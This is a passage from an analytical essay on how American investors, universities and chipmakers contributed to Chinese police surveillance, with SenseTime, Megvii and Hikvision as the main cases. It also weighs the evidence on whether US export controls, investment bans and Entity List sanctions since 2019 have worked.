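These institutions invested in SenseTime or Megvii as limited partners, which means they committed money to a fund and the investment firm managing it chose the companies. Suppose a teachers' pension plan commits $100 million to a $5 billion technology fund before the manager has picked most of the companies. Two years later, the manager puts $200 million into a facial recognition company. Because the plan supplied 2% of the fund, about $4 million of that investment is the teachers' money. The teachers may learn of it from the manager's next report or from a journalist.

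A limited partner usually cannot veto the purchase or simply ask for its money back. Ilya Strebulaev, a finance professor at Stanford, told Mac that limited partners can influence the overall portfolio, including its sectors, when they negotiate the agreement, but take no part in decisions about particular companies. A Silicon Valley investor said some agreements rule out industries such as firearms or gambling, but had never seen a clause dealing directly with human rights.

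It would therefore be unfair to say that the Texas teachers' plan knowingly financed police surveillance when it signed up with Silver Lake. The charge is stronger after May 2019, when Mac wrote to these institutions and published the results. From then on they knew, and though they could not undo the investment, they could question the manager, ask for an exclusion in the next agreement or stay out of the manager's next fund. Of the 14 plans invested through Silver Lake, only the Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association answered Mac on the record. It said that it had limited rights as an investor in the fund but was in contact with Silver Lake "to further evaluate any exposures and risks". Princeton said it had no control over an outside manager's decisions. That is true of individual deals, but Princeton does choose its managers. Gary Rieschel, Qiming's founding managing partner,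 said the firm had sold nearly all its Megvii shares over the previous year and would not say how much it had made.

Megvii told Mac that it did not design its products to target ethnic groups. It also denied ever having a contract with a police video laboratory in Xinjiang, although a researcher had found that Megvii announced at a 2017 security fair in Urumqi that it would be the laboratory's official technical support unit.

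The findings also led Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Tom Suozzi to call for scrutiny of the institutions' ties to the two companies, according to BuzzFeed News' *US Lawmakers Want An Examination Of The US Money Funding Surveillance Tech*. The pension plan for public employees in Florida, Rubio's state, was one of Silver Lake's limited partners.

Elizabeth Lynch was not persuaded by the book's case against hardware makers but found its case against investors much stronger. Lynch wrote in Commonweal that these investors "can hardly claim ignorance", because American funds, retirement systems and universities were still putting money into SenseTime and Megvii in 2019, two years after SenseTime advertised its work with the police. Lynch is right about Silver Lake and Qualcomm. A firm that buys shares in SenseTime knows which company it is dealing with and makes more money if SenseTime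 sells more to the police, whereas a hard drive maker may lose track of its product after two or three resales. But Lynch goes too far in judging the retirement systems and universities the same way, since they had often committed their money before anyone chose which companies to invest in.

### Universities and researchers

Chin and Lin write in their book that academics, technology companies and investors "played vital roles" in nurturing the surveillance state. In interviews, the two reporters have offered much less evidence for the role of academics than for their claims about chips and money. Their fullest example of American scientific influence is Qian Xuesen, who left the United States in 1955. The evidence for the best-documented recent case, MIT's partnership with SenseTime, comes mainly from Hawkins.

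Tang Xiao'ou, a co-founder of SenseTime, earned his doctorate at MIT in 1996. In February 2018 he returned to help announce an alliance between the university and his company, which later funded 27 research projects involving about 50 MIT academics. In this case, the money went from China to the United States. MIT's disclosures show three donations totalling $8.5 million in 2018, made through a Hong Kong foundation. A person familiar with the matter told Hawkins that SenseTime gave another $1 million to $4 million in 2019.

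SenseTime gained a famous partner while it still owned its share of SenseNets, but it is less clear whether it gained any technology. Richard Lester, MIT's associate provost, told Hawkins that MIT academics had chosen the projects, that the results would be published and that MIT owned any intellectual property. If that is accurate, SenseTime's engineers could have read the results without paying for them. After the blacklisting, MIT said it would review the relationship, but it did not return the donations.

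The company's main technology also seems to have come from elsewhere. The laboratory Tang set up in Hong Kong in 2001 developed the facial recognition software that preceded SenseTime. Much of the later improvement probably came from data. Tang's slides at MIT showed that the number of faces his researchers used rose from 300,000 in 2015 to 200 million in 2017. Privacy law would have made such a collection hard to assemble in many other countries. MIT gave Tang part of his training and later lent its reputation to his company, but that is much less than building a police system.

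Others have since found more extensive research ties. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) announced a study by the consultancy Strategy Risks, and describes the two state-backed laboratories studied as embedded in China's surveillance apparatus. Researchers at MIT, Stanford and Oxford had collaborated extensively with the laboratories, and some of the resulting work acknowledged American and British government funding. Unlike in the SenseTime alliance, Western public money helped pay for some of this research, but a joint project with such a laboratory does not establish that the police used the results.

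## US sanctions and the evidence on whether they worked

The Commerce Department had kept the Entity List since 1997, mostly to stop exports that could help foreign organisations make weapons. In October 2019 it added Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and five other surveillance and AI companies over their role in Xinjiang. Hawkins wrote that this seemed to be the first time the department had used the list to punish companies for human rights abuses. Lin also told Barboza that nobody had used it that way before the Trump administration.

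The existing legal test allowed this because officials may list a foreign organisation if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. They treated the repression in Xinjiang as a foreign policy matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), which took effect on 9 October, covers 28 organisations: the eight companies, Xinjiang's regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus under it and one police institute. The department described all 28 as "implicated in human rights violations and abuses". It accused the police of "engaging in" activities contrary to American foreign policy and the companies of "enabling" them.

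### How an Entity List entry works

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments decides which organisations go on the list. It can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

For these 28, the department by default refuses licences for any goods or technology covered by US export rules, except a few items such as medical products that protect against chemical agents. The licence requirement applies whether the listed organisation is the buyer, a middleman or the end user, so a Chinese reseller needs a licence to pass an American hard drive on to Hikvision, just as Seagate would.

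Hawkins explains that the rules cover a product made abroad only if American content makes up at least a quarter of its value. If an American company designs a $100 chip that is made in Taiwan and contains $20 of American content, the company can ship it to Hikvision without seeking permission.

SenseTime had another way around the sanctions, because American companies could not sell to its listed Beijing entity but could still sell to others in the group. Lin told Barboza that SenseTime itself said, when it sold shares to the public in 2021, that only one of its entities was on the list. Its entry, under the name "Sense Time", gives a single address in a Beijing science park, whereas Hikvision's gives three, including one in Urumqi.

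A SenseTime company in Shanghai, for example, could not lawfully pass an American chip to the listed company in Beijing, but its engineers could train recognition software on the chip and send the Beijing company a copy. The gap is therefore more useful to a software developer than to a camera maker, which has to put the chips inside its products.

### The measures since 2019

In December 2021 the Treasury Department banned Americans from buying shares in SenseTime's parent company. The Treasury said a SenseTime subsidiary in Shenzhen had developed software to determine people's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. SenseTime called the accusation unfounded. The company postponed its upcoming share sale in Hong Kong and excluded American buyers, but it still raised about $740 million before the end of the month.

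Unlike the Entity List, the chip controls of October 2022 restrict sales of chips above a performance threshold to any buyer in China, so it doesn't matter which SenseTime company places the order. Benson and Goldstein (2026) write in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that Nvidia then designed two slower chips, the A800 and H800, to stay under the threshold, and that Washington restricted those too in October 2023. By their account, Washington later let approved Chinese customers buy some more advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, but Beijing blocked Chinese companies' large orders to help its own chipmakers and gain leverage over access to the best Western chips.

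The US government has since tightened the controls again. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires data centres that use advanced American chips to get a licence before providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences to ship such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Its stated aim is to stop companies from getting round the controls by renting computing power in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

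The outbound investment rules, which took effect on 2 January 2025, address the kind of investment that Silver Lake and IDG made in SenseTime. They ban Americans from making new investments in Chinese companies that develop AI for mass surveillance, among other uses. A pension plan that invests through a fund is exempt if the manager makes a binding promise not to use the plan's money for a banned deal, which gives plans a reason to ask questions before committing money. In December 2025 Congress wrote a broader version of the programme into law and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to issue the regulations.

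The US government has also tried to restrict unlisted subsidiaries. From 29 September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company extended to any company in which it held at least 50% (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Stakes were added together, so the rule covered a company if one listed company held 30% of it and another held 20%. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) describes the rule's suspension from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension was due to end after a year, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027, so the rule is not in force as of December 2026.

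Even in force, the rule might not have closed the gap at SenseTime, because it extends only to companies that a listed company owns. If SenseTime's parent owns the Beijing and Shanghai companies separately, listing the Beijing company leaves the parent and the Shanghai company free to buy. The Treasury's ban covers the parent, but it restricts trading in shares and does not trigger the subsidiary rule.

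| Measure | In effect from | What it restricts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List entries for the eight companies | October 2019 | Sales of American goods and technology to the listed companies | No expiry date; removal takes a unanimous vote |
| Treasury ban on SenseTime shares | December 2021 | American purchases of shares in the parent company | No expiry date |
| Chip controls | October 2022 | Sales of the most powerful chips to China | In force, with some chips open to approved buyers; extended to remote access in November 2026 |
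| Outbound investment rules | January 2025 | New American investment in certain Chinese technology companies | In force; Congress has ordered a broader version |
| Subsidiary rule | September 2025 | Sales to companies that listed companies own by half or more | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Whether US sanctions have worked depends on which goal they are judged by. Washington might want to stop American companies from taking part in repression, to slow the development of surveillance technology, or to change Beijing's behavior.

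### American parts after the listings

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross promised that the 2019 listings would stop American technologies from being "used to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*.

That did not happen quickly. Two months later, Marketplace reported that the blacklisted companies were still using essential American components. They had stockpiled parts beforehand and found some alternative suppliers in Asia and Europe. Ambarella, a Californian chip company that supplied Hikvision, told investors in November 2019 that it could lawfully keep shipping some chips made abroad and expected no significant impact from the listing. When Hawkins asked in 2020, SenseTime board member Xu Bing said the company had "a sufficient level of hardware ...". Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia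 Group consultancy, believed that some of the listed companies were buying American chips from unofficial resellers.

Stockpiles run out, so evidence from the first year can't show whether the sanctions worked. Some of the later evidence comes from Intel's own marketing. Baker-White (2025), in *Before Trump Deal, Intel Worked With Chinese Companies Sanctioned By U.S*, found that Intel's website named Uniview, a surveillance company that Washington had sanctioned in 2024, as a "titanium member partner". The site also carried a brochure, with a release date of 11 March 2025, for a Uniview surveillance product built with Intel technology. Other material on the site quoted Hikvision praising its "in-depth cooperation with Intel". The Uniview brochure is better evidence because its release date falls after the sanctions, while the Hikvision material is undated and may predate the 2019 listing.

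Intel did not dispute the partnerships. Much as it had in 2019, it said that most of its products are general-purpose parts sold through third parties. This does not prove that Intel broke the law, since it may have had licences or Uniview may have bought the chips elsewhere. But a company that wanted to end its part in surveillance would be unlikely to advertise a sanctioned surveillance company as a leading partner.

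Another gap is that some goods are too ordinary to control. In *Hardwired Repression*, Kondi (2026) examined an October 2024 contract worth about $113,000 for a vocational school at Yanqi in Xinjiang. The school is run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under US sanctions. The contract specified 15 Hikvision facial recognition devices, five for the cafeteria and ten for building entrances, each able to hold 50,000 faces. When a student breaks a curfew, the system sends an alert with a photograph. Ten desktop computers with Intel processors and Nvidia GeForce graphics cards were to handle the facial recognition.

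Anyone can buy a GeForce card to play video games, and the models in the contract fall below the chip controls' threshold. The US government could lower the threshold, but it would then be restricting parts for home computers in a country of 1.4 billion people. C4ADS (2026), the research group that published the study, instead recommends that the government require exporters to check where such goods end up when they are destined for regions with documented atrocities. These checks would help with large orders, but exporters could not trace ten desktop computers bought from a shop.

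Lin told Barboza that supply chains are so murky that it was "hard to tell" whether the Entity List had been effective. That is still a fair assessment. The Associated Press reported that the flow of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, so the listings and the publicity around them probably reduced American involvement. But they did not end it, and some of the remaining involvement was legal.

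### The effect on the technology

The Entity List appears to have done little to slow the listed companies at first. SenseTime's 2019 revenue was about $750 million, well above the previous year's, but the listing came too late in the year for that figure to show much about its effect. Better evidence comes from late 2020, when Feng and Xue reported in *China’s AI unicorns aim to reduce reliance on government surveillance business* that supply problems for SenseTime, Megvii and the facial recognition company Yitu had been smaller than feared. The three companies had a more pressing problem in China, where they depended on government orders for surveillance cameras and the market had become saturated.

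Blacklisting still hurt some companies. Megvii postponed a share sale in Hong Kong in December 2019, after the exchange reportedly asked for more information about the blacklisting. Triolo also understood that many of the blacklisted companies might be losing important software engineers.

Lin thought the chip controls had done far more. In 2023 she told Gaslit Nation that they were the "biggest hit to China's AI industry in general". Chinese companies were rationing their best chips, buying on the black market, or combining older chips to match the performance of a newer one, but none of this worked as well or as cheaply as buying from American companies. When asked, she said she thought it was "safe to conclude" that China's progress in AI had slowed.

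Her answer was about AI in general. The first detailed evidence about a surveillance company came from Benson and Goldstein's study of leaked files from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet firewall. *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026) reported their research in The New York Times. Geedge's researchers wanted to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to combine people's location histories, browsing and social ties, so they could profile people they considered "harmful" and predict what those people would do next.

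In documents from 2024, the researchers discussed "GPU limitations". They then moved towards knowledge graphs, an older technique that stores people, places and the links between them and needs much less computing power. They also looked for ways to get more out of the Nvidia A800s they already had. Benson and Goldstein conclude that progress "appears to have slowed".

This is good evidence that a shortage of chips held back one project, but weaker evidence that the controls caused the shortage. Benson and Goldstein themselves say that Chinese demand for GPUs was surging at the same time, and that Geedge had to compete with companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The leaked files also end in 2024. Nothing in them supports the broader claim that the controls were "quietly suffocating Beijing's surveillance ambitions", which reads more like advocacy than a finding. Both researchers advocate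 stricter controls.

Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Lohn (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips.

The controls also came too late for the kind of surveillance Chin saw in Xinjiang in 2017. Police there already had facial recognition, and the Yanqi contract suggests that a gaming card is now enough to run it. Any slowdown is more likely in newer systems that need large models, but the controls have not stopped those either. In 2025 Hikvision introduced AcuSeek, which lets a user type a description of a person or vehicle and retrieve matching video. The launch does not show how quickly Hikvision would have developed it with free access to American chips, but nearly six years on the Entity List had not kept the company from selling new AI products.

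Elizabeth Lynch, the reviewer who found the book's case against hardware makers unpersuasive, expects sanctions to achieve little in the long run. Lynch is probably right about the technology. Analysts warned as early as 2019 that the listings would speed up China's investment in its own chips, and Beijing's decision to block orders for Nvidia chips suggests that it now cares more about replacing American chips than buying them. Benson and Goldstein agree that denying China GPUs "is not a permanent solution", but argue that delay is still worthwhile because it gives democracies time to prepare defences. This is a reasonable argument for the chip controls, but delaying China's access to new chips does little for people in Xinjiang, who already live under older surveillance systems.

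### Beijing's conduct

Lin values the listings partly as "a very clear political message" from the United States, as she told Barboza, that what was happening in Xinjiang was wrong. Nicole Morgret of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group in Washington, told Hawkins in 2020 that they were "the most concrete action" so far. Otkur Arslan, a Uyghur activist in the Netherlands, thought they were "symbolic at best" and had seen no sign of improvement in Xinjiang.

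Chin did not comment on sanctions in the interviews with Barboza and Gaslit Nation, but he discussed outside pressure more generally with Gaslit Nation. He said that the internment camps he saw had looked permanent, yet in 2019 the authorities began to release some people and close some camps. "I personally believe, I think, it had an effect," he said of the world's attention to Xinjiang. He called this a counterfactual, since nobody can know what Beijing would have done without it.

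Chin has some grounds for the belief. Several former prisoners told him during his years of covering human rights in China that their treatment improved while they were in the news, with better food or a softer pillow. But a government can easily treat a few well-known prisoners better, whereas closing camps means changing a policy. Chin's belief is also about attention rather than sanctions. The Entity List entries came in October 2019, so they cannot explain releases earlier that year, though Beijing may have expected some punishment.

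Kondi instead calls the closures "a tactical shift". In her account, the authorities wound down the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020 and replaced them with a more dispersed system of forced labour. The two views are partly compatible. Outside attention may have made the camps too embarrassing to keep but not persuaded the party to give up control. Chin himself says that an immense amount of control remains. If Kondi is right, the pressure changed the form of the repression more than its severity.

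There is little sign that the sanctions changed how Beijing uses surveillance. Baker-White reports that in 2020, after the first listings, Hikvision, Uniview and the listed camera maker Dahua helped the Chinese government write standards for race-based surveillance. In 2024, Geedge was working on ways to predict dissent.

Washington has also given people reason to doubt its motives. It announced the 2019 listings during tense trade talks, and Matt Sheehan, who writes about technology in the two countries, told Hawkins that many in China saw them as an attempt to undercut leading Chinese companies "with a gesture to human rights". The suspension of the subsidiary rule adds to that impression. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated the suspension's extension in November 2026 as trade news, and officials in Beijing have reason to see it the same way, because they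 obtained relief from an export restriction by bargaining over trade, with no change in Xinjiang.
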